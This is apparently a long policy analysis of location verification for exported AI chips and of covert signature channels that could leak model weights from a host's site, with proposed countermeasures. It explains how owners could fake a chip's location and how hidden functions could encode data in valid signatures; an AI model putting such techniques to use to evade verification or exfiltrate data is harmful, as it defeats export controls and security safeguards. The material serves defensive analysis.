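A chip could use satellite navigation to report its position, as a phone does. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), advises against relying on this alone. The signals may not reach chips inside a data centre, and researchers have faked them with equipment that cost about $200. Where owners have a reason to cheat, IAPS prefers delay-based location verification, which measures how long a chip takes to respond.

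A landmark server, which is a computer at a known location, sends the chip a fresh random number to sign and return, as in attestation, and records how long the reply takes. This exchange is often called a ping.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip between server and chip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200*t* kilometres, so the chip is at most 100*t* kilometres from the server.

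Suppose landmarks A and B are 400 kilometres apart on an east–west line, and landmark C is 300 kilometres north of their midpoint. All three ping the same chip.

| Landmark | Reply time | Greatest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 milliseconds | 250 kilometres |
| B | 2.5 milliseconds | 250 kilometres |
| C | 2 milliseconds | 200 kilometres |

The chip has to be inside all three circles. The circles around A and B overlap in a strip 300 kilometres long and at most 100 kilometres wide, with an area of about 20,000 square kilometres. The circle around C covers only the northern tip of that strip, which leaves about 1,500 square kilometres, an area small enough that it could identify a city but not a building.

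Real replies are slower, because the chip needs time to sign and internet routes are rarely straight. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres, although the cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. If all three replies in the example took 50% longer, the area where the chip could be would grow from 1,500 to about 72,000 square kilometres. Methods that allow for typical network delays have had a median error of less than 10 kilometres with well-placed landmarks, but an owner who controls the network can make its delays unusual.

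A slow reply makes a chip look farther away, so a chip at its declared location might fail the check because of a poor connection, but a distant chip can't pass by delaying its reply. A distant chip might pass if its reply travels by radio, which is faster than fibre at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second. An inspector who wants a limit that holds for any technology has to assume the chip could be up to 150 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip reply time, instead of 100. After trying this stricter test with real reply times, IAPS expects that chips at their declared locations would often fail it, perhaps more than half the time.

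### How a host could fake a location

The inspector has to allow extra response time for poor connections, and a cheating host can exploit it. IAPS gives the example of Kaliningrad, a Russian territory about 100 kilometres from Gdansk in Poland. A chip in Kaliningrad with a direct line could answer a landmark server in Gdansk in as little as one millisecond. If the inspector gave chips in Gdansk two milliseconds to answer, the chip in Kaliningrad would pass as one of them. IAPS estimates that renting a private fibre over that distance would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, a small expense for the owner of thousands of accelerators.

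Someone who extracted a chip's signing key could put the key on a computer next to the landmark and keep the chip anywhere. To prevent this, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a key. The method re-identified up to 100% of the GPUs in small tests. A host should be wary of this approach, because the monthly pseudonyms described earlier can hide a chip's key but not a fingerprint that the inspector measures directly.

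A cheat could also take over the landmark servers. In research that IAPS cites, manipulating a third of them shifted the estimated location by about 700 kilometres. Landmarks inside the host's territory give the most precise results but are the easiest for the host's agents to reach. An inspector with sole control of the landmarks, on the other hand, could invent a slow reply and accuse the host of smuggling. Both sides would therefore want to examine the servers and keep them under joint seal.

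### What repeated checks reveal

A rival learns very little from one round of pings to a known site but more from repeated rounds, even if the estimated location never becomes more precise.

Chips in the same hall have almost identical reply times, since a kilometre of fibre adds only a hundredth of a millisecond to a round trip. They often share network addresses too, and they all go silent if the site loses power. An inspector can use these similarities to group chips by site and count them. IAPS suggests that regulators could look for large clusters in this way and roughly estimate the size of the model in training. It considers this impractical if location errors exceed several kilometres, but shared addresses and outages would still help the inspector. At the host's 150-megawatt site, the count would add little to what the supplier's sales records show, but for an undiscovered military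 cluster of 500 chips, it would reveal the project's existence and size.

Missing or slower replies could reveal that chips have been moved. If 2,000 chips stopped replying for three days and then took two milliseconds longer to reply, the host might have moved them 200 kilometres farther from the landmark. IAPS notes that a change in the network could have the same effect, so the inspector could ask about the delay but would not have grounds for an accusation. If the whole site stopped replying, a rival would quickly learn of the outage and, in a war, could use it to judge whether an attack had worked.

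The host can't prevent this just by having each chip answer less often. If every chip answered once every 30 days at a random time, 100,000 chips would still send about 139 replies an hour, and an hour without any would be obvious. The host should instead ask for one short session a month in which all the chips answer. The inspector would need to choose the time at random and give little notice, because always using the same hour would make cheating easy.

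Network addresses can reveal the operator, because public registries list the organisations that hold them. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the security firm Lava. Through GPU monitoring tools that were openly accessible on the internet, Lava found more than 12,000 GPUs at just over 2,000 public addresses and linked them to nearly 300 organisations. Thirty-two were Nvidia B300s, which are subject to strict American export licensing, at addresses that appeared to be in China. For these, the tools gave the exact model and a unique identifier for each GPU. Lava cautioned that someone might have routed the traffic through China from hardware elsewhere. A location service that stored chip identities with network addresses would hold much of the same information as these monitoring tools.

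### Adding delay to hide a site

The host can make the inspector's estimate of the chip's location less precise by delaying its replies. Suppose the site is 40 kilometres from a landmark, and the landmark is 500 kilometres from the nearest border. Over a direct fibre, the round trip would take 0.4 milliseconds and place the chip within 40 kilometres of the landmark. If the host delays each reply so that the round trip takes 4.5 milliseconds, the inspector knows only that the chip is within 450 kilometres, still inside the country. The possible area grows from about 5,000 to 636,000 square kilometres. A rival would then need about 19 more bits of information to find the right square kilometre, instead of 12.

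A small gateway at the edge of the host's network could add the delay. The chip would need no changes, and the host could certify the gateway much more easily than an accelerator. The inspector would not have to trust the gateway, because added delay cannot make a distant chip seem closer.

The two sides would have to agree on which signal speed to assume. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a reply after 4.5 milliseconds could come from 675 kilometres away, on the far side of the border. An inspector worried about radio links would require a reply within 3.3 milliseconds, and the host would have to answer within three milliseconds to prove that the chip is within the same 450 kilometres.

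The host also has to choose the delays carefully. If it added a random delay of up to 4.1 milliseconds to each reply, the fastest of 100,000 replies would have almost no added delay and would reveal the true distance. If it added exactly 4.1 milliseconds to every reply, the inspector could still compare reply times at several landmarks to work out how much closer the chip was to one than another, because the added delay would be the same at each. Four landmarks would normally be enough to calculate both the delay and the location.

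It is safer to make all the sites in range answer a given landmark in the same total time. Sites 40, 150 and 350 kilometres from the landmark could all answer in 4.5 milliseconds if their connections were direct enough, and the inspector could not tell them apart by timing. The host could also send the replies through a shared national gateway to hide the operators' network addresses.

The host has much less room to add delay near a border. If the landmark were 40 kilometres from the site but only 60 kilometres from the border, the host would have to answer within 0.6 milliseconds, or 0.4 milliseconds under the stricter assumption about speed. A direct fibre allows an answer in 0.4 milliseconds at best, so under the stricter assumption the host could add no delay and would need to negotiate another kind of check.

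IAPS treats added delay mainly as an attack, because it can make a chip's location uncertain enough to include a permitted country. It recommends a hard time limit, after which a chip's answer no longer counts as proof that it is outside a restricted area. A host can add delay within such a limit without weakening the proof that its chips are in the country, but the inspector would no longer notice if chips moved from a commercial site to a military one 300 kilometres away. This may be acceptable for export enforcement. Under an agreement that limits the work at particular sites, the inspector would probably also insist on logs or visits.

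### Comparing ways to limit the answer

The host and the inspector can also limit what a location check reports.

| Design | What the inspector learns | What could go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer for each chip | Whether the chip is in the agreed country | Moves to another site in the same country |
| Landmarks run by a third party | Only the agreed answer | The same moves, and false timings if someone takes over the landmarks |
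| Aggregated report | How many chips answered from the country | Which chips are missing, and losses too small to change a rounded total |
| Inspection of an air-gapped site | Which chips are there that day, and the site's exact address | Moves between visits |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended software that would let owners prove that their chips were not in China. A yes-or-no answer reveals one bit per chip. But the landmark has to measure the reply time to produce that answer, and its operator could keep the measurement. A host that doesn't trust the operator should therefore add delay even if the inspector is only supposed to receive a yes or no.

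A neutral organisation could run the landmarks and keep the measurements to itself. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggests that independent auditors could carry out export checks, though the United States has no system for accrediting them. A neutral operator would be an attractive target for theft, since its records could cover sites in every participating country. The host should still use a shared gateway and added delay, so that stolen records would not reveal its sites.

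Reporting only the total number of chips would conceal individual chips, but changes in the total could reveal a site. If the total fell from 100,000 to 98,000 one month and recovered the next, a rival could infer that a site with about 2,000 chips had been offline. Rounding to the nearest 5,000 would hide the change, but the inspector would then miss 2,000 smuggled chips. A random sample might suit both sides better. If 2,000 of the 100,000 chips had left the country, an inspector who checked 230 at random would have about a 99% chance of picking at least one of them. The answers would reveal only whether each of those 230 chips was still in the country.

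A chip that does not respond might have failed or be in storage rather than abroad. Avellar warns that delay-based checks give little information about chips in shipping or warehouses. The host would need to produce some of the unresponsive chips for examination. Otherwise, an inspector could reasonably treat them all as missing.

An air-gapped military site, which has no connection to outside networks, can't answer pings. Connecting it would create a new route for stealing its secrets. Inspectors could visit instead, but they would need the address and would see the building, which would reveal far more about the location than a ping. The host could avoid this by bringing randomly chosen servers to an agreed building. If 2% of its servers had gone abroad, a sample of 30 would have about a 45% chance of including at least one of them. The inspector would have to give too little notice for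 the host to bring a missing server back from abroad.

Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but too costly for routine use, and warns that owners could stage remote video inspections or fake them with AI. Physical visits can also mislead inspectors. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes a case in which American prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors. Having each chip sign a fresh number during the visit would expose a replica without a working chip, although someone with a stolen key might still produce the signature.

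### What the Chip Security Act would require

The current political dispute is about American export enforcement, in which the receiving state has not negotiated any of these protections. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that chips had gone to the wrong buyers or been tampered with. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* notes that the Commerce Department would set the standards, and predicts that location verification would be the main method. GeoComply itself works on location verification.

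The bill does not require pinging. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that companies could also comply through site inspections or sworn statements. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points out that periodic on-site audits would let air-gapped data centres stay offline. In December 2026, Congress was close to adopting a requirement that Eastland, in Business Standard, describes as location tracking or "inventory monitoring" that can prevent chips from being diverted to countries such as China. An inventory could reveal less than pinging about when a site is active, but more about what equipment it holds.

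Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* also quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be interpreted as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing limits what a chip can do outside a permitted area.) The clause would prevent the government from using this law to demand a kill switch, but would not by itself prevent a chipmaker from adding one. It is therefore weaker than the Action Fund's claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms. Congress could also require kill switches later, and Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, already plans a bill that would make advanced chips check for a valid licence before they connect.

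The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the final package.

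Eastland's sources said that the Act and two related bills had changed little, but negotiators had yet to release the final text and Congress still had to pass it. Congress will probably pass it, having passed a defence bill every year for half a century. A host should still check the enacted text for the kill-switch clause and the alternatives to pinging.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia had already developed software to estimate where its chips were. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as an optional program for customers to install. It uses the confidential-computing features of recent GPUs and estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in.

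The released product, Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on the customer's servers reads telemetry and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Fleet Intelligence works with the H100's generation and the next two, and those two also support attestation. Nvidia says that the software cannot change how the chips operate, and that its GPUs have no remote shutdown mechanism or built-in physical tracker.

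A host can examine an open-source program before installing it, which makes certification easier, but it can't examine Nvidia's cloud service in the same way. Exame reports that the service shows chip use, temperature, power draw and faults. Chaudhuri and colleagues showed that power and temperature alone can reveal a model's family, though Fleet Intelligence may send far fewer readings than they used. If a host installed the software just to prove its location, it could give a company in the rival state the kind of telemetry that the host had tried to keep out of its usage logs.

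Nvidia began to require the software in November 2026, at first for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners. On 30 November, it extended the requirement to neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. These companies will have to let Nvidia verify the identities and locations of their hardware during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

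TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. It also has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during inspections, so an affected company can't yet tell how much it would have to reveal.

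It is also unclear who can access the collected data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November, before the wider requirement, that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. That would give a commercial customer some protection, but a state host could not confirm it from outside, and the rival's government might order Nvidia to change the arrangement.

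### The dispute over tracking

Supporters of location verification, such as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue that the United States has no reliable way to find out where exported chips end up (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, AI Frontiers). Even an imperfect check would help investigators decide which companies to examine first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that smugglers could defeat software checks more easily than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that the checks would still deter large projects, which would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips.

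The evidence on cost also favours the supporters. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen found pinging more cost-effective than physical inspections, according to a summary of their study on the *export controls* page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They concluded that the best system would probably combine pinging with a small number of inspections. Infobae dates the finding to September 2026. IAPS estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

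For an honest buyer, the best argument for location verification is that checks on individual chips might replace broader restrictions. IAPS suggests that better tracking could reduce the need for export bans or licence requirements that apply to whole countries. A state that wants the chips for commercial use might reasonably prefer proving which country they are in to losing the right to buy them.

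The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. IAPS's own results support part of this objection. If chips in their declared locations often fail the strictest distance test, companies could spend a lot of time explaining false alarms. An exporter might also have to answer for a customer's poor connection or a change in network routes between countries.

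The claim that tracking is unworkable has become harder to defend since then. Foster said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the bill's requirements, but he added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision to require its own software is stronger evidence, because it shows that Nvidia thinks the system can work with customers who install the software and want to remain customers. It is still uncertain whether the system would work against a smuggler, or against a state willing to build private networks and extract keys.

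According to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, industry executives also warn that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups say it would cede more of the world market to Chinese companies. If that happened, the United States would know less about where the world's AI chips were, because more of them would come from companies outside its control. The size of the effect is hard to predict because buyers may accept tracking if they have no comparable alternative.

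A foreign host's most serious objection is that a tracking service could reveal its sensitive sites. A rival can already find many large data centres from satellite images and permits, but a central database could also reveal small sites, how many chips they hold and who operates them. A hacker who broke into the company running the database could obtain data from many countries, and a government with authority over that company might get the data without hacking. Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors.

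Supporters respond that companies, not the government, would have to prove where the chips were. IAPS also says that owners would make verifiable claims about approximate locations, without invasive monitoring by another party. This reassures an American company more than a foreign state, because Nvidia is under American jurisdiction and requires the software specifically to support American government inspections.

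The bill's stated purpose does not require such a map. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said ahead of a Senate hearing in December that exported chips should carry a tag showing which country they go to. Yes-or-no answers with added delay could show the country for most sites without giving their coordinates. But the Commerce Department would choose the standards, which would determine whether companies had to report a country, precise locations or a list of the equipment at each site.

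## Finding and closing hidden channels in permitted reports

Every function examined so far ends with a message leaving the host's building, and the host has judged those messages by their declared contents. But a message can also carry undeclared information. Suppose a chip only has to report that it is in the agreed country and sign the report. If many different signatures would be valid, a hidden function could choose one that encodes part of a cryptographic key. The rival would get that part of the key, while the host would see only a truthful report with a valid signature.

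A covert channel is a hidden way of sending information through a system that is supposed to send something else. Cryptographers call it a subliminal channel when it uses a signature or other data that proves a message is genuine. The idea of a subliminal channel came from an arms control problem that closely resembles the AI host's.

### Simmons and the missile silos

According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a way in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union would have needed signed messages that it could check and the United States could not forge. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, discovered that such signatures could contain undetectable covert channels.

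According to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), trucks would have moved 100 missiles and some dummy loads between the silos so that a Soviet attack could not target the missiles. Each silo would have had a sealed unit with a missile sensor, a transmitter and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. When queried, the unit would have transmitted "missile" or "no missile" with a cryptographic checksum. More than 100 "missile" responses would have revealed a violation.

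The Americans could have read every answer, but Soviet engineers would have decided how the module calculated the checksum. Ten bits are enough to number 1,000 silos, so a module that hid two bits in each checksum could have identified its silo in five answers, if it could detect its location.

Some details are doubtful. According to ScienceBlogs, Simmons wrote his longer account about 20 years after the discovery and based its illustrations on notes he no longer understood. A reader of the site also doubted that SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty, limited Minuteman missiles in the way the story requires. The US National Security Agency accepted that the method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the scheme, and Simmons attributed this to its cost rather than to the flaw he had found.

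*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) independently supports the part that matters most to an AI host. It says the two states wanted sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report facts such as the number of missiles but not their location. Both therefore had to study how the other's equipment might secretly send out forbidden data. Simmons published the problem in 1983 as a puzzle about two prisoners whose warden reads all their messages. Anderson and Petitcolas call this a ruse to interest academics in a question that was then classified.

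An accelerator is in much the same position as the Soviet module. A company in the rival state designed it, it sits in the host's building, and it signs messages for the inspector. The module could have leaked little more than its location, but an accelerator could also leak the model weights and customer data it handles.

### Why a valid signature can hide bits

Authentication always requires redundant information. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives the example of a 48-bit message followed by 16 agreed bits, all encrypted together. The receiver rejects any message that decrypts without those 16 bits, so a forger who guesses has one chance in 65,536. Simmons showed that a sender could use some of this redundancy to hide data, but that doing so weakens authentication. Hiding ten bits would leave six to stop a forger, whose chance would rise to one in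 64.

A sender can hide information in a message only if the message has at least two valid versions. For example, the squares of 2, 7, 8 and 13 all leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. If the message is 4 and any number below 15 whose square leaves that remainder is a valid signature, the signer has four signatures to choose from, and the choice can carry two bits. The host can check the signature by squaring it, but can't tell whether the signer chose it randomly or deliberately. Real schemes of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that only someone who knows a secret can find the square roots.

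Later schemes left room for far more. In one by Taher ElGamal, which Simmons analysed, the public values include a prime number *p* and another number *w*. The signer has a secret key *u* and picks a fresh random number *r* for each message *m*. The signature consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*, that satisfy:

*x* = *wʳ* (mod *p*)

*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1)

The signer calculates *x* from *r* and then solves the second equation for *y*. Anyone can check the result with the signer's public key. But the signer can use a secret message as *r* instead of a random number. Anyone who knows *u* can then recover the secret message by solving the second equation for *r*.

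With *p* = 23, *w* = 5 and *u* = 7, for example, the message 13 has the valid signature (10, 3) if *r* is 3, and (20, 1) if *r* is 5. Someone who knows the key can recover the hidden number from the first signature by calculating 13 − 7 × 10 = −57, which is equivalent to 9 (mod 22), and dividing by the signature's second number, 3, to get *r* = 3. The host doesn't know the key, so it sees only two valid signatures for the same message.

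Simmons calculated that about a third of the bits in such a signed message carry the message, a third prevent forgery and a third are spare. The hidden message can therefore be as long as the visible one. By 1998, he estimated that the most popular schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits per signature, up from a couple of bits when he began.

The receiver needs the signing key to read this wide channel, and could therefore also forge the signer's messages. A vendor that had kept copies of its chips' keys could do both. But the host would not be safe even if nobody had copies. *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (May, 1993) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which Simmons described two narrower channels that don't require the key. They exist in a US standard derived from ElGamal's scheme, carry far fewer bits and take more computation.

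A simple narrow channel works by trial and error. The chip signs the same message repeatedly until the last eight bits of the signature match eight bits of the secret, which takes 256 attempts on average. Hiding 20 bits would take about a million attempts. If the chip first encrypted the secret with a key it shared with the rival, the chosen bits would look random to everyone else.

### Why the host should be able to predict every bit

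The host has to read each report before it leaves, so nobody should encrypt it in a way that prevents the host from reading it. The inspector loses nothing by this, because the report contains only facts the host already knows about its own chips. The inspector relies on the signature, which the host can check but can't forge. Simmons calls this "authentication without secrecy". He traces the term "host" to systems designed to monitor a ban on nuclear tests.

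The choice of cryptography affects when the host can read the report. If the same key encrypts and decrypts, a host that already had the key could forge messages. The inspector would therefore hand over the key only after the host had forwarded the message, and the host would have to trust the inspector until then. With separate keys for signing and checking, the host can check every message before forwarding it.

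As well as reading the report, the host has to compare it with what it expected, because only bits that the host can't predict can carry secrets past it. A good report therefore gives the inspector new information that the host can predict entirely. For example, if a report gives the number of chip-hours used that day, the inspector learns a figure it didn't know, but the host can calculate the same figure from its own records and would notice if a hidden function changed it.

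Anderson and Petitcolas point out that a sender can hide data in whatever part of a message seems redundant, but a warden who works harder may learn to model that part too. The host is better placed to do this than most wardens because it owns the machines and runs the jobs. It can work out most of each report in advance on its own computers, including the hashes of approved software and the totals for each job.

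### Finding the free choices in a report

The host can start by listing everything that could differ between two reports with the same meaning. The table shows how many bits each difference could hide.

| Free choice | Example | Hidden bits | What the host should require | What the inspector gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | A 256-bit number added by the chip | 256 | No random number from the chip alone | Nothing, if its own nonce proves the report is fresh |
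| Signature | A fresh random number behind each signature | Up to a couple of hundred | One valid signature, or shared randomness | Compatibility with some existing chips |
| Order | Reports from eight chips in any order | 15 | Sorting by an agreed number | Nothing |
| Timing | Sending at any second within an hour | 12 | A fixed time | Immediate reports |
| Optional fields | Ten fields that may be present or absent | 10 | Every field in every report | Very little |
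| Length | Up to 255 blank spaces at the end | 8 | A fixed length | Free-text explanations |
| Rounding | A reading with 100 plausible values | 6.6 | Fewer digits | Precision |

These amounts add up quickly across a large site. The order of just 58 reports could carry a 256-bit cryptographic key, because there are more than 2²⁵⁶ ways to arrange them. The order of all 100,000 reports could carry about 1.5 million bits, or 190 kilobytes.

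The two sides have to agree on the report format before the chip signs anything. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied by asking whether father was dead or deceased. A host can't reword a signed report this way, because changing even one character makes the signature invalid. The agreement should therefore permit only one way to write each report, down to the order of the fields and the number of digits, and the host should reject anything else.

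Telemetry is harder to fix because physical readings contain noise. Suppose each chip reports its power draw every second to a tenth of a watt, and the host's own meter is accurate to within five watts. A hidden function could report any of about 100 values without contradicting the meter. Across 100,000 chips, this could hide 5.7 × 10¹⁰ bits a day. At that rate, the chips could send the compressed 20-gigabyte copy of a model in about three days.

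If the chips instead reported an hourly average to the nearest ten watts, each reading could carry about one hidden bit, and the same theft would take 183 years. But the inspector would lose the second-by-second readings that Rahman and Tajdari's training detector needs, unless the detector ran inside the building as suggested earlier.

Results from an AI model can cause the same difficulty because they can vary slightly between runs. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control this variation. If a report included a hash of such a result, a hidden function could try slightly different versions until the first ten bits of the hash matched a secret, which would take about 1,000 attempts. The host could not object if it could not reproduce the exact result. It should therefore agree to hashes only of things it can reproduce exactly, such as files and job records.

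### Closing the channel in the signature

A deterministic signature scheme avoids random numbers, but it closes the channel only if the chip follows the scheme's rule. The rule derives *r* from the message and the chip's secret key, so the same message always gets the same signature. The host doesn't have the key, so it can't check that the chip followed the rule, and a signature made with a different *r* still passes verification. Asking the chip to sign the same message twice would not help much, because a hidden function could use the same improper *r* both times.

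A signature scheme is safer if each message has exactly one valid signature. RSA, a widely used signature method, has this property if the format is fixed and the manufacturer generated the key properly. The chip then can't change any bit of a signature without making it fail the check. These signatures may be several times longer than other types, but they can hide less. The host still needs proof that the key is sound, because a rigged key could allow several valid signatures for one message, as in the example with four square roots.

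Alternatively, both sides can contribute to the random number. The chip picks a secret number *a* and gives the host *wᵃ*, from which the host can't feasibly work out *a*. The host then sends a random number *b*, and the chip signs with *r* = *a* + *b*. The host can check that the *x* in the signature equals *wᵃ* × *wᵇ*. The chip has to commit to *a* before seeing *b*, so it can't choose *r*, and once *x* is fixed, only one *y* fits. The host never learns *r*, so it can't use the signature to calculate the signing key.

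Even then, a chip could abandon the exchange whenever the resulting signature would not carry the bits it was built to leak. Hiding one bit this way would take one failed attempt on average, and hiding eight bits would take 255. The host should therefore count failures and remove any chip that has too many. In the common elliptic-curve version of these signatures, each signature also has a second valid form, so the choice between the two could hide one more bit. The host can prevent this by accepting only the form with the smaller number.

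An inspector may have an honest reason to resist some of these rules. In *The Practice of Authentication*, Simmons (1986) uses the term "splitting" for letting the sender choose among several valid messages with the same meaning. In some systems, the best defence against forgery requires splitting, because a forger can't tell which version to expect. With modern signatures, the inspector can usually give up splitting because the secret key already makes forgery infeasible.

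Changing the chips is the harder problem, because both solutions would probably require new firmware for existing accelerators, signed by the vendor. Until that firmware exists, the host could keep the chips' signatures inside the building. A separate device that both sides had examined could check them and send the inspector one combined report with one signature. The host would have only one outgoing signature to worry about, but the inspector would have to trust the device.

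### Sending reports through the host's link

The host should build and control the last machine that handles a report before it leaves, which can be a simple gateway. The daily procedure could be:

1. The host's computers calculate the expected report from its job records and the agreed software hashes.
2. The gateway compares the chip's report with the expected version and rejects any difference in content, format or length.
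3. The gateway checks the signature and, if the scheme uses shared randomness, confirms that the chip used the host's number.
4. The gateway puts the reports in the agreed order, with a standard entry for any chip that has not answered.
5. At a fixed time, the gateway sends the whole set over a one-way link and keeps a copy.

Equipment supplied by the inspector might hide data in the brightness or exact timing of its light pulses. To remove these variations, the gateway should read the pulses as ordinary data and generate new ones instead of passing on the originals.

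A one-way link can be an optical fibre with a light source at the host's end and only a detector at the other. The rival could not use it to send instructions to a hidden function or ask for missing pieces of a stolen file. But attestation requires the inspector to send a nonce, so the host would need a second one-way link for incoming messages, and a 256-bit nonce sent over that link could contain an instruction to a hidden function.

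To stop the inspector from using the nonce to send the chip a command, the host can hash the nonce together with a random number of its own and give the chip only the result. The host then discloses its number so that the inspector can repeat the calculation. The result depends on the inspector's fresh nonce, so the host can't have prepared the reply in advance. It also depends on the host's number, so the inspector can't choose what the chip receives.

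The inspector will worry that a gateway run by the host could alter or suppress reports. Altering a report would invalidate its signature, and the inspector would notice if a report didn't arrive at the agreed time. If the inspector has a sealed device in the building, an optical splitter could also send that device a copy of the outgoing signal, so it could confirm that the gateway had forwarded its messages unchanged. The host would have to make sure that the device had no other way to send data out.

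*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a paper from Sandia, goes further by linking two or more authentication systems. Each party has to trust only the part it contributed, and nobody can forge the data unless all the parties collude. The paper calls this a "complete technical solution", but it assumes that a suitable data-gathering system already exists and considers only later manipulation of the data. An accelerator with a hidden function would not satisfy that assumption.

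With fixed reporting times, an inspector might learn of a problem a day late, which matters little for a rule about training runs that last for months. Location checks can't wait for a fixed time, because the chip has to answer within milliseconds. The gateway can instead make every answer take the same total time, as described earlier.

### How much could still get out

Suppose the host misses one free choice, and each of its 100,000 chips can hide 256 bits in a daily report. The chips could then send 2.56 × 10⁷ bits, or 3.2 megabytes, a day. Stealing a one-terabyte model (8 × 10¹² bits) at that rate would take 312,500 days, or about 856 years, but a single report could leak a 256-bit key.

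The time would be much shorter if the reports were larger or more frequent, or if the thief accepted a compressed model.

| Hidden capacity | Bits a day, whole site | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time to send 20 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits a day for the whole site | 256 | 86 million years | 1.7 million years |
| 256 bits per chip, daily | 2.56 × 10⁷ | 856 years | 17 years |
| 256 bits per chip, hourly | 6.1 × 10⁸ | 36 years | 260 days |
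| A whole 2-kilobyte report per chip, daily | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 14 years | 100 days |
| 256 bits per chip, every minute | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ | 217 days | 4 days |

The number of reports matters as much as their length. An inspector who could request attestation at any time could turn a harmless channel into a dangerous one by requesting it every minute. The host should therefore negotiate a maximum number of requests along with the report format.

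These figures slightly understate how long the theft would take. Each chip holds only part of a large model, and the receiver has to know which part each report contains. Numbering the pieces of a one-terabyte model would use about 36 of the 256 bits and raise the time from 856 years to almost 1,000. The chips would also have to send some pieces more than once, because the receiver could not ask for lost reports again.

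A training method could leak much faster. Even the largest written recipe in the earlier inventory, at 10⁷ bits, would fit into less than half a day's reports. A rival might need only a summary of the most important settings, which could take 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, and would fit in four reports. Four bits would be enough to reveal which of 16 known techniques the host was using.

The hidden function would have to find that information first. A designer could program it to look for particular settings in common training software, but recognising and summarising an unfamiliar method would be much harder. In principle, a small AI model on the accelerator could write the summary, although the host might detect the memory and computing time it used.

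### Setting an upload limit

The host can set a limit on outgoing data based on how long it wants to protect the weights. To make stealing the 20-gigabyte copy take at least ten years, it would have to limit the site to about 4.4 × 10⁷ outgoing bits a day, or 438 bits per chip. A typical signature is 512 bits, so the inspector would have to accept a combined report instead of a separate one from each chip.

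Gloria Z points out that a cable's bandwidth limits how much data can leave even if other security measures fail. An ordinary network cable is far too fast to provide a useful limit. At one gigabit a second, it could carry a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. A 300-bit-a-second link would let out at most 2.6 × 10⁷ bits a day, almost exactly the amount in the first calculation. Sending 100,000 separate two-kilobyte reports over it would take two months, but sending a single combined two-kilobyte report would take less than a minute.

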